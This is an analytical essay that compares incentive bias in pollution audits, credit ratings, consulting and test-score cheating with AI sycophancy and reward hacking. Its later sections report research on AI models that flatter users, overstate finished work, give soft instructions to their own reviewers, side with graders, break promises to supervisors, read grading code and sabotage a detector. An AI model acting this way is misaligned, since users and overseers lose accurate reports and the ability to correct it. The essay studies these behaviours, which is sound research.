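*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which the researchers and the board changed the arrangement for 233 of 473 plants, chosen at random. Each of these plants had to accept an auditor whom the researchers assigned at random. A central fund paid the auditor 45,000 rupees whatever the readings were, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a fifth of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit. In the second year, pay also depended on how close an auditor's readings came to the re-checks. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

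Near the end of the second year, the colleges took readings at plants under both systems, so Duflo and colleagues could compare the auditors' reports with independent measurements of the same pollutants at the same places.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to re-checks | 56% | 62% |
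| Boiler dust just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Boiler dust just under the limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |

Under the usual system, auditors overstated compliance by 29 percentage points. The reform cut that to about 5. For boiler dust, auditors under the usual system reported nearly three-quarters of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a reading is legal but not suspiciously good. Re-checks found 59% of the plants over the limit, compared with the 7% auditors had reported, which rules out the possibility that the readings clustered there because plants cut pollution only as far as the law demands.

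The reform changed how firms reported, rather than attracting more honest firms. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, and these firms reported higher pollution at the plants where the client wasn't paying them. The trial can't separate the effects of the reform's parts, because every plant in the reformed group got all of them. The accuracy bonus may have had an effect of its own, since reported pollution at those plants had been falling over the first year and jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began. This evidence is weaker than the main comparison because nobody randomized the bonus's timing.

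Plants also polluted less when auditors reported honestly. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the reformed system, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. The decrease in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions but stayed above the limit, so the increase in the share of readings within it was also too small to distinguish from chance. The board keeps its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme readings, so these plants had the most to fear. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few very high readings at plants under the usual system. With the top 1% of readings capped, the reduction falls to 0.11 standard deviations.

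The Gujarat study is the best evidence that it matters who pays, but it is weak evidence about unconscious bias, because an auditor who reports a reading without taking it knows that it is invented. The same firms measured properly where they had reason to, so they already had the skill. Moore's advisers, by contrast, tried to be accurate for a bonus and failed. The difference may lie in the task. An honest auditor only has to write down the pollution reading from an instrument. Valuing a company takes judgement, and if that judgement is biased from the start, it stays biased even when the person means well.

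### Paying for a credit rating

Credit ratings are more like valuations than measurements. A rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay, and investors use the grade to decide what interest to demand. At most large agencies, the borrower pays for the rating. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Günter Strobl and Han Xia, who compared the grades the same companies received from an agency that charged the companies and from one that charged investors. The grades differed more where the agency that charged companies plausibly had more business to lose.

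The last finding is the most informative. Two agencies could disagree for many reasons, such as different methods, but it isn't obvious why a difference in method would grow with the size of the customer. The study can't show whether the analysts knowingly skewed their grades. Another comparison cited by Duflo and colleagues suggests the same pressure inside a single agency. Its internal surveillance team judged complex mortgage-era securities more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side, and the gap between their judgements predicted later downgrades.

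### Fewer faults in American audits

After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors, but left companies paying for their own audits. Its inspectors check some of an audit firm's work for cases where the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence. *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026) gives the latest results, from inspections of parts of 780 audits.

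| Auditors | Deficient audits, 2024 inspections | Deficient audits, 2025 inspections |
|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
| Big Four, US firms | 20% | 8% |
| US firms outside the global networks, over 100 clients | 52% | 18% |
| US firms outside the global networks, 100 clients or fewer | 53% | 32% |
| Foreign firms in the global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Foreign firms outside them | 76% | 58% |

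In 2023 the overall deficiency rate had been 46%, according to the PCAOB. *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026) points out that inspectors choose audits largely by risk, so these percentages don't describe audits in general. A deficient audit also doesn't necessarily mean the accounts are wrong. According to *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), by the Center for Audit Quality, the profession's own association, only one of 312 audits reviewed at the largest firms led a company to correct its published figures. This is somewhat reassuring, but companies correct only the mistakes that somebody finds.

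The improvement may be smaller than it looks. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) calculates that a fall as large as the Big Four's would happen by chance about once in 14,000 times. Earlier trends pointed to a rate of 14% to 17%, but the actual rate was 8%. Since 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises the board, has replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget. Audit firms can also challenge draft findings in private before the board publishes them. The post suggests, as speculation, that inspectors or their superiors have gone easier on the largest firms.

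The other rows of the table don't fit that suspicion well. Deficiency rates fell by even more percentage points at smaller American firms, which have less political influence. A general relaxation could explain that, but then the rate at foreign firms in the global networks should have fallen too, and it rose slightly. Real improvement could account for much of the pattern. Whatever the cause, the deficiency rate is also a proxy, and an authority that wants good news has some control over it. It measures whether auditors collected enough evidence, not whether they favoured the client.

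### Consultants and the economics of agreement

Often nobody outside a company reads the advice it gets from a consultant, so the client is the only judge. Canice Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) explains why this can spoil the advice even when the client wants the truth. The paper is about workers and managers, but its logic also applies to consultants and clients. A manager who can't observe whether a worker's opinion is right can only compare it with the manager's own. Rewarding agreement encourages the worker to investigate carefully, because two people who study the same question well tend to agree, but it also encourages the worker to find out what the manager already thinks.

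An example with invented numbers shows how much accuracy the client can lose this way. Suppose a client's hunch about the size of a market is typically off by 2 units and a consultant's study by 1, where these are standard deviations and the errors are unrelated. If the consultant reports the study honestly, the client can combine it with the hunch and typically be off by only about 0.9.

Now suppose the client pays more the closer the report comes to the client's hunch, which the consultant can pick up from conversation to within about 1 unit. The consultant earns the most by giving the study a weight of one-sixth and the overheard hunch a weight of five-sixths. Even a client who knew these weights and used them to estimate the study's result would still be off by about 1.9, which is hardly better than having no consultant. The report will look excellent, though, because it closely matches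 what the client already believed.

If the consultant didn't know what the client thought, the best way to match the client's hunch would be to report what the study found. The damage comes from knowing the client's opinion and wanting the fee, even if the consultant has no wish to deceive. Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better with flat pay, which removes the reason to echo the manager but also the reason to work hard. Holmström and Milgrom reached a similar conclusion about jobs that can be only partly measured.

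There is much less direct evidence on consultants than on auditors. Consultants' reports are usually confidential, and nobody can re-check a recommendation the way the engineering colleges re-checked a chimney, because a company that takes the advice can't also find out what would have happened without it. Moore's mock advisers are the nearest thing here to a test. Only 17% of those who could win future business from the client endorsed the client's valuation as it stood, compared with 50% of those on a fixed fee. Most of the first group proposed changes, and two-thirds of those changes were more demanding, setting a still higher price for a seller or a still lower one for a buyer. With fewer than 20 advisers on each kind of pay, this is at most a hint that advisers can please clients by improving on what they hoped for. It is believable, though, since a consultant who only agrees gives the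 client little reason to hire again.

### Assistants that agree

Researchers have studied sycophancy in AI systems since the early 2020s. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2023), Ethan Perez and colleagues described large models that repeated users' political views back to them. Models did this even before any training on human ratings, so some of the behavior comes from imitating text by people, who often write for readers who agree with them.

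Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues examined five AI assistants in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). The assistants praised an argument more when the user said they liked it. They often dropped a correct answer when the user said it didn't seem right and asked whether they were sure. To look for a cause, the researchers studied the comparisons that developers use to train reward models. They found that a match with the user's stated beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer a rater would prefer. Both raters and reward models sometimes chose a well-written flattering answer over a correct one. In a related 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues, approval rose but accuracy hardly did, though Fluri and colleagues later found faults in the experiment.

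A slight preference among raters can produce a strong habit in a model. Suppose that, when two answers are otherwise equally good, raters choose the one that agrees with the user 56% of the time. The reward-model formula then gives that answer a lead of 0.24. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the original model, so training can multiply the odds of the favoured answer by at most e^(lead/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 11, and a model that used to agree half the time would agree 92% of the time, a limit that real training only approaches.

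If raters could recognise a correct answer and preferred it to an incorrect one 73% of the time, its lead would be 1, and accuracy would easily outweigh agreement wherever the two conflicted. Training for approval should therefore produce the most flattery on questions where raters can't tell who is right, which includes most personal advice.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of it praising poor ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. A few days later, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company explained that it had added, among other changes, a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It thought the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

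The thumbs-up works much like the future business in Moore's experiment, because the customer sets the reward after hearing the advice. Before the update's release, OpenAI's usual tests looked good, and users in a limited trial liked the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went with the favourable results. The evidence that persuaded OpenAI to release the update therefore came partly from the same users whose approval had shaped it.

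The company made this diagnosis itself and didn't publish an experiment isolating the effect of the ratings. The speed of the withdrawal supports the view that AI is easier to correct than a profession. But this flattery was so crude that ordinary users laughed at it. A model that was only slightly too encouraging would have received the same good ratings and fewer complaints.

### What users get and what they prefer

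Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 models on questions about personal life. On 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, the models endorsed what the user had done 47% more than human advisers did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was at fault. Readers had blamed the writer in all of these posts, but on average the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases.

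Cheng and colleagues counted only answers that clearly endorsed or declined to endorse the user's action. For the ordinary requests, that typically left 885 of the 3,027, so the endorsement rate for those requests describes only the minority of answers that took a side. In the Reddit sample, readers had blamed every writer, so a model could disagree with them only by excusing a writer. A model that chose at random would also have excused about half of them.

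A better test asks a model about the same quarrel from each side. ELEPHANT, a benchmark paper by Cheng and colleagues, tested models this way and found that they told both parties they were not in the wrong in 48% of cases. Poor judgement alone would sometimes produce that result, but a model with a settled view of the quarrel would not.

Cheng and colleagues also ran two experiments on the effects of flattery, with 1,604 participants in total. In one, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model set up either to flatter them or not to. The flattering version endorsed users about as often as commercial models did. Compared with people who used the other version, those who talked to it rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher in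 quality, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. The experiment measured only what people said they would do, so some may have made amends anyway. Even so, a company that trained a model on those ratings would be favouring the version that left users more convinced they were right and less willing to apologise.

Researchers disagree about how to measure the problem. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 106 experts, 94% of whom called sycophancy a significant problem in current systems. The experts mostly agreed that giving in on a question of fact counts as sycophancy, but were divided on gentler behaviour, such as softening criticism to spare the user's feelings. Ye and colleagues also reviewed 70 papers, of which 44 dealt with models that openly gave up a correct answer and only one with models that quietly lowered their standards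 to suit the user.

The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. SycEval, which tests whether a model gives way when the user disputes a fact, ranked Google's Gemini the most sycophantic of the models it covered. ELEPHANT, which tests advice, ranked Gemini the least sycophantic. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported changes that reduced sycophancy, but the model remained substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5, and its successors may behave differently. Still, the result suggests that a company can fix the form of sycophancy it measures and leave another in place. Work on models' internal activity cited by Ye and colleagues supports this, because researchers could turn agreement and praise up or down separately.

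A model is sometimes right to agree with a user. Suppose it thinks answer A is 60% likely and B 40%, and a user who is right four times out of five on such questions says B. The odds for A fall from 3:2 to 3:8, so the model should now put A at about 27% and switch to B. One of the definitions that Ye and colleagues describe therefore counts only how far a model moves beyond what the user's opinion justifies as evidence. Applying it requires an estimate of how reliable the user is, which nobody has for quarrels between friends.

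### Flattery with nothing to gain

An auditor knows which client is paying and roughly how much, but a chatbot receives no fee, and its parameters don't change during the conversation. If it flatters the user, the cause is usually its training, in which other people approved of earlier answers. Ye and colleagues describe sycophancy as a pattern in what models write, without assuming intent. The closest human parallel is Moore's advisers on a fixed fee, who also favoured their clients without being rewarded for it. But those advisers had taken on a role for one client that day, whereas a model has the same tendency with every user.

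The two kinds of behaviour respond to different changes. In Gujarat, audit firms reported honestly at one plant and falsely at another in the same season, depending on who was paying. A model that has acquired a habit of flattery will still flatter a user who can't reward it. But Cheng and colleagues could set up a version that flattered less, whereas Moore's advisers stayed biased even when offered money for accuracy.

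Auditing and AI assistants also differ in who is harmed. A lenient audit benefits the company and harms investors, who want the truth. In Gujarat, the pollution board wanted accurate readings, and the reform took the choice of auditor away from the plants that didn't want them. An assistant's user is both the customer and the person misled, and users in Cheng's experiments preferred the version that misled them. Anyone who wanted to protect users from flattery would have to overrule their ratings and risk losing them to a competitor.

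A bank that reads an audited report knows that any bias probably favours the company, and can be more cautious. An AI assistant's bias favours whoever is using it, so its errors can cancel out in an average. In Moore's first experiment with advisers, the sellers' advisers gave estimates that were $3.6 million too high on average, and the buyers' advisers gave estimates that were $4.2 million too low. The overall average was $13.7 million, almost exactly the expert panel's figure.

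## When gaming becomes deliberate

Teachers may think that drilling pupils in a test's format helps them, but they can't think that about erasing the pupils' wrong answers. Innocent ways of making results look good are more worrying if the people and AI systems that use them tend to move on to deliberate gaming. In that case, the milder faults of current AI systems are a warning of worse ones.

### Teachers who changed the answers

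In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for signs that teachers in Chicago's elementary schools had altered answer sheets. One sign was many pupils in a class giving the same run of correct answers to hard questions, often after missing easy ones. Another was scores that jumped one year and dropped back the next, as they would if the pupils had never learned the material. At least 4% to 5% of classrooms a year showed these signs too strongly for chance to explain. The true share could be higher, because a teacher who changed a few scattered answers would leave no such pattern. Cheating became more common in low-scoring classrooms after the city's accountability policy began, so some teachers were responding to the stakes.

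In 2002 the school system let Jacob and Levitt check their method by having its staff retest about 120 classrooms under supervision (*Catching Cheating Teachers*, 2003). Classes with suspicious answers lost more than a year's worth of progress on average. Classes that had made large gains with ordinary-looking answers kept them, so some teachers had cheated and others had taught well under the same incentives.

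In Atlanta, principals helped organise the cheating. Investigators working for Georgia's governor examined 56 schools where pupils' answer sheets had unusual numbers of wrong answers changed to right ones. In 2011 they reported cheating at 44 of them and named 178 teachers and principals, 82 of whom confessed. A jury convicted 11 former employees of racketeering in 2015. The superintendent had warned principals that they would lose their jobs if scores didn't rise within three years, and she replaced about 90% of them over a decade. That policy removed principals who reported honest but disappointing scores and kept those who got good scores, even by cheating.

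Rachel Aviv's *Wrong Answer* (The New Yorker, 2014) follows a mathematics teacher at one of these schools. He first opened sealed test papers to see the questions, and later joined colleagues in correcting pupils' answers. He knew he was cheating, but he sincerely believed he was protecting his pupils from a system that would label them failures.

### Invented data and shredded files

In *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?* (2009), Daniele Fanelli combined surveys of researchers. About 2% admitted fabricating, falsifying or modifying data or results at least once. Asked about colleagues, about 14% said they knew of someone who had falsified data. The two figures are compatible. If 2% of scientists have done it and each respondent knows eight colleagues well enough to find out, about 15% will know a culprit (1 − 0.98^8). But scientists have good reason not to confess, even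 anonymously, so 2% is probably too low.

Up to a third of the scientists surveyed admitted to less serious practices, such as dropping data points on a gut feeling. Even if every fabricator started this way, most people who used these practices said they went no further. The Dutch psychologist Diederik Stapel, who invented data for dozens of papers, later wrote that his fraud began with changing a few disappointing numbers in a real dataset. But someone caught inventing data has a reason to describe it as a gradual slide, and one confession can't show how often small adjustments lead to fabrication.

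Arthur Andersen approved misstated accounts well before Enron collapsed. It signed off on the 1992 to 1996 accounts of Waste Management, a rubbish-collection company that overstated its profits by more than a billion dollars. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the auditors had found many of the errors and proposed corrections. When the company refused, they agreed to let it write off the errors over as long as ten years, and signed the accounts anyway. Andersen paid a $7 million fine in June 2001. That autumn, as regulators began to look into Enron, Andersen's staff in Houston shredded large quantities of Enron documents.

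In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned Andersen's conviction for obstructing justice, because the judge's instructions had allowed the jury to convict without finding that its people knew they were doing wrong. Shredding files under a routine policy looks the same from outside as shredding them to defeat an investigation. The difference is what the people involved knew and intended, which was hard to establish even with e-mails and witnesses.

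### Does a small lie lead to a bigger one?

Neil Garrett and colleagues tested this in *The Brain Adapts to Dishonesty* (2016). Eighty volunteers looked at pictures of a jar of pennies and advised a partner, who had a poorer view, how much money was in it. In some rounds the volunteer earned more, and the partner less, if the partner guessed too high. The volunteers got no feedback and no punishment for lying. Their exaggeration grew over these rounds, but not over rounds where exaggerating helped only the partner. In the 25 volunteers whose brains were scanned, the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, responded less as the lies continued, and larger drops in its response tended to precede larger increases in lying.

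This fits the idea that dishonesty becomes easier with practice. But every volunteer had the chance to tell small lies first, so the experiment can't show that the small lies caused the larger ones. The volunteers may instead have learned that lying had no consequences. Either explanation gives a school or an audit firm reason to punish small offences early. The second is more relevant to AI, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour scored well, whether or not the model has any discomfort to overcome.

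### Agents that admit it when asked

The apparent-success-seeking described in Greenblatt's Redwood Research essay seems to fall between innocent habit and deliberate cheating. When Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published paper and try some variations, it often skipped substantial parts without saying so in its report. If an AI reviewer pointed out a gap, the agents tended to call it future work or a documented limitation. They were much more responsive when a human user merely hinted that something was missing. Agents that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to softer reviews. Occasionally an agent's report convinced a reviewer instructed to look for exactly the kind of cheating the agent had done.

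Greenblatt would call a human colleague who behaved like this "pathologically dishonest". But when asked, the agents readily admitted that they hadn't finished, and Greenblatt had not seen Anthropic's models tell a direct and obviously intentional lie. Greenblatt guesses that most of this behaviour comes from various habits that did well in training and work more like subconscious drives than a plan. Training on hard-to-check tasks may have rewarded agents for skipping the parts where they could visibly fail and not saying so.

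Two habits could explain why an agent oversells its work and then admits the truth. Training can reward both reports that look complete and honest answers to direct questions. A model that has learned both habits will oversell until somebody asks. But the quick admission shows that the agent had access to the truth while it was writing the misleading report. Greenblatt considers the possibility that the model as a whole is more misaligned than the character it presents in conversation.

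The timing of the behaviour also suggests habit. Opus 4.5 often declared a task finished just before it ran out of room for more text, perhaps because agents in training failed when they ran out. Opus 4.6 has five times as much room but still tended to stop well before it needed to, though the problem was less severe. These are one user's impressions from unusually hard tasks, and Greenblatt acknowledges that it often isn't clear whether the agent was unwilling or unable to do better.

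### Siding with the grader

A habit should persist even when the grader, the process that scores a model's work, stops rewarding it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Ordinary tests can't measure this, because a model that serves the developer and a model that serves the grader will behave the same way as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants.

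Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether a model sides with its grader or with company leaders when the two want different things. They trained one copy of the model on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers in which the grader preferred one style of code and the leaders preferred the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If the first copy used its grader's preferred style in 80% of its programs and the second copy used that same style in 30%, the gap of 50 points would mean that the model sides with the grader. A negative gap would mean that it sides with the leaders. The researchers didn't state the preferences in the request because models sometimes treated that as a test. One model chose the style users wanted because it reasoned that graders would reward that choice.

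To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please company leaders. The method usually identified whom each model was trained to please, but the model trained to please users sided slightly with the grader on three of four tests. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to that model's training rather than to the method. If they are wrong and the method is biased towards the grader, changes in measured reward-seeking between versions of a model are better evidence than the level in any one version.

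They then tested four snapshots of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later snapshots sided more with the grader against users, company leaders and an invented European law. Results changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. If later snapshots had merely absorbed the documents better, the gaps in those conflicts should have grown too. The increase was clear on two of the four tests that the researchers had also used to check their method, and uncertain on the other two.

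Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to complete its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| What the documents claimed | Early snapshot | Late snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, and leaders want honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty, and leaders want the task finished | 24% | 9% |

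A model loyal to the company's leaders would have broken its promise more often in the second case. In one record the researchers chose as an illustration, the late snapshot wrote "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor" and went ahead.

The late snapshot had already been breaking the promise about as often before it saw the documents, so they didn't teach it to lie. Learning that the grader valued honesty did change its behaviour. This is encouraging if the grader can tell whether the model is honest. On hard-to-check tasks it often can't, and such a model would then have little reason to be honest.

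OpenAI did not release these snapshots, and o3 is an old model. But Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training scores fell. This suggests the model was using information about the grader, whether or not its written reasoning mentioned it.

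The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports a course project that tried to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3. The model's developers have published versions from before and after RLVR, which is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The effect didn't appear. Olmo 3 may have had too little of this training, or too narrow a range of tasks, to develop the tendency. The o3 result may also depend on something particular to OpenAI's methods.

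### Why varied training could favour reward-seeking

Working out what the grader wants can help on every kind of test, whereas a trick that exploits one kind is useless on another. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, gives a mathematical account of what makes a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and checks it on several training set-ups. The account predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, including reward-seeking.

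A simplified example shows why. Suppose a model chooses among approaches according to their weights, and a trick for one kind of task starts with 1,000 times the weight of reasoning about the grader. Training has 20 rounds, and each round doubles the weight of any approach that earns a reward in it. If every round uses the same kind of task, both weights double 20 times, so the trick keeps its 1,000-fold lead. If the rounds are instead divided equally among ten kinds of task, each with its own such trick, each trick's weight doubles only twice. The weight of reasoning about the grader still doubles 20 times, ending up about 260 times that of any one trick.

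In *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model by Alexander Meinke, more variety in training can likewise make up for reward-seeking being rarer at the start. But doing the task as intended also works on every kind of task, so variety should favour that too. Reward-seeking gains an advantage over honest work only where the score departs from what the developer wanted. Varied training could therefore be safe if the scores are accurate, but worse than narrow training if they are exploitable.

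The starting model also matters. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, and found it harder than expected to get models to learn to cheat. Models in the Qwen 3 family tended not to carry a habit of cheating from one problem to another, while OpenAI's open models, the GPT-OSS family, did so much more readily. A theory of training pressures has to include such differences to predict what a particular model will learn.

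### From cheating on tests to sabotage

A model that only wanted high scores would have no reason to do harm that earned it nothing. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported worse behaviour than reward-seeking in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training it began to misbehave in ways that no score had rewarded. When they asked it to help build a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the tool 12% of the time.

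The likely explanation is that, in the text a model learns from, people who cheat also tend to do other bad things. Training that makes a model cheat may therefore also make it act like that sort of person. MacDiarmid and colleagues tested this by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It went on cheating, but the wider misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. The rewarded acts were the same in both cases, so the spread of misconduct must have depended on how the model interpreted them. Ordinary safety training worked less well, because it made the model behave in conversation but left much of the misconduct when the model worked as an agent.

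Other experiments have found less spread from cheating to wider misconduct. The UK's AI Security Institute reproduced the experiment with open models, which learned to cheat reliably but showed wider misconduct only in some runs. Researchers have also trained GPT-OSS 120b and the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 to cheat on coding tasks without first giving them any documents about cheating. Both cheated often, and GPT-OSS often wrote in its reasoning that it was about to cheat. Yet both scored close to zero on tests of sabotage and similar misconduct, except for one test that Kimi sometimes failed even before the training. The results may differ because the documents in Anthropic's experiment helped to link cheating with bad character, or because the models differ.

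Højmark and colleagues applied their method to versions of these two models that had learned to reward hack. On one feature of coding style, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for GPT-OSS and from 2 to 15 for Kimi. So training a model to cheat can make it much more responsive to the grader without leading it to sabotage. Reward-seeking and wider misconduct seem to be separate dangers, and a developer who tests for only one could miss the other.

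### Guessing what the experimenter wants

Psychologists have long known that volunteers try to work out what a study is about and then behave accordingly. In 1962 Martin Orne called the cues that prompt this "demand characteristics". Orne had been looking for a task so pointless that people would refuse to continue, and gave volunteers 2,000 sheets of additions. After five and a half hours they were still working, and the experimenter gave up. In another version, volunteers had to tear each completed sheet into at least 32 pieces before starting the next. They carried on for hours, and when Orne asked why, they tended to say they had thought it was a test of endurance.

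Language models may do something similar. They have read about graders, safety tests and AI training, so they can often guess what an evaluator is looking for. A correct guess tends to raise the score, and reinforcement learning then makes guessing more common. Schoen and colleagues studied the same early and late snapshots of o3 in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). The share of records in which the model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be under evaluation rose from 2% in the early snapshot to about 21% in the late one. The training between the two was meant to improve the model's abilities, and nobody had asked it to think about evaluators.

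This explanation requires no hidden goal. Orne's volunteers wanted to be good subjects, and a model may lack even that goal. The explanation is also compatible with Højmark's results, because a model that guesses what evaluators expect will side with the grader too. It differs from the theory of scheming in what it predicts when nothing in a task suggests an evaluation. A model that had only been guessing should go back to doing the task in the ordinary way, while a schemer would still have its goal and a better opportunity to pursue it.

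Existing records can't settle this, because the tasks in safety tests nearly always look like tests. Some behaviour also fits both accounts. Snapshots of o3 searched their working folders for the grading program and read it, which could be scheming or just a very direct way of finding out what the examiner wants. Even under the harmless explanation, if a model behaves well because it has guessed that the test is about honesty, the test measures how well it guesses.

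### Telling habit from strategy

A model may have cheated deliberately even if its developer never intended it to, and we can ask whether it did without deciding whether models have conscious aims. A behaviour is deliberate in this sense to the extent that it depends on information about what it will achieve. Someone who locks the front door out of habit will lock it even when a friend is about to arrive, whereas someone who locks it to keep strangers out will leave it open for the friend.

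By this standard, the late o3 snapshot broke its promises largely on purpose, since changing its information about the grader changed what it did. Much of what Greenblatt describes looks like habit. An agent trying to please its user would have responded when Greenblatt told it to be thorough, and Opus 4.5 barely did. But the same agents made excuses to AI reviewers and gave way to human hints, so they were at least somewhat sensitive to who was checking. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* takes a middle position, describing current misbehaviour as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly like that of a system motivated mainly by doing well in training and evaluation. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that such motives come in several kinds with blurry boundaries, and that AI systems are unlikely to have a pure version of any of them.

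Self-deception is harder to define for a model than for a person. In people, it means that their private judgement is biased too. Moore's advisers, for example, stayed biased even when they would have earned more by being accurate. In a model, the equivalent would be a false report that matches its internal representation of the facts, which researchers can sometimes read from its activity.

| What researchers do | Habit | Self-deception | Strategy |
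|---|---|---|---|
| Change what the model has learned about the grader | Behaviour stays the same | Its judgement shifts towards whatever the grader now favours | Behaviour shifts, but its judgement of the facts doesn't |
| Ask whether the work is finished, and reward accuracy | It answers accurately | It still says yes when the answer is no | It answers accurately if that pays better than hiding the truth |
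| Convince the model that nobody will score the work | Behaviour stays the same | The bias persists at first | Behaviour changes |
| Compare the report with the model's internal activity | There is little sign of the grader | Both contain the same mistake | The activity contradicts the report |

Greenblatt's agents gave the accurate answer in the second row. This is evidence against self-deception but not against strategy, because they had no evident reason to hide the truth from a user who asked. It would be more informative to ask again when admitting the gap would lose them a reward. The o3 snapshots behaved like strategists in the first row, but they might not on other kinds of task. Højmark's measure also doesn't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other goal.

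The test in the third row could help separate those two, but it is the hardest to run, because a model that has read about safety testing may not believe an assurance that nobody is watching. Greenblatt also describes how a developer could make the problem worse by accident. Suppose training rewards gaming on some tasks, and the company tries several training methods and keeps the one whose models behave best with customers. This favours models that game the training tasks and behave well everywhere else. Some of them may have learned different habits for different settings. A schemer would behave the same way, because gaming the training tasks would protect its goal from being trained away, and good behaviour elsewhere would keep the model in use.

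## Whether errors surface and remedies transfer

Some remedies for misleading work don't depend on knowing why it was misleading. For example, a journal can agree to publish a study before anyone has the results, which helps whether the researchers would have cheated or only fooled themselves. Schools, science and auditing have tried several such remedies, and developers can copy most of them in AI training, though not always the part that makes them effective.

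### Deciding before the results are in

When researchers preregister a study, they record the hypothesis, sample and analysis before they see any data, so they can't pick a convenient analysis afterwards. A registered report also removes most of the reason to want a positive result, because the journal reviews the plan and accepts the study in advance.

In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Scheel, Schijen and Lakens checked whether psychology articles supported the first hypothesis they tested. Of 152 standard articles, 96% did, compared with 44% of 71 registered reports. The 96% is unlikely to reflect everything psychologists tried, because studies with an 80% chance of detecting a true effect would succeed only 80% of the time even if every hypothesis were true. With the same chance of detection and a 5% false-positive rate, 44% of results would be positive if about half the hypotheses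 were true.

However, nobody randomly assigned the studies to a format. Researchers may choose a registered report when they doubt a hypothesis or want to replicate an earlier study, and such studies would produce more null results in either format. Scheel and colleagues say only that reduced bias is a plausible factor. O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, found relatively little evidence on whether the format was working as intended, and set out to compare registered reports with closely matched standard articles.

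Nearly all large heart trials are published in a journal, so a comparison of them misses fewer studies. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 trials of drugs and supplements funded by the US government's heart institute. From 2000 on, every one of these trials had publicly declared its main outcome in advance.

| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
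|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | None | All |
| Significant benefit on the main outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| Significant harm on the main outcome | 1 | 1 |
| Compared the treatment with a placebo | 60% | 64% |

Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome. If investigators had been free to present one of those as the main result, up to 14 trials (56%) could have reported success, almost the same share as before 2000.

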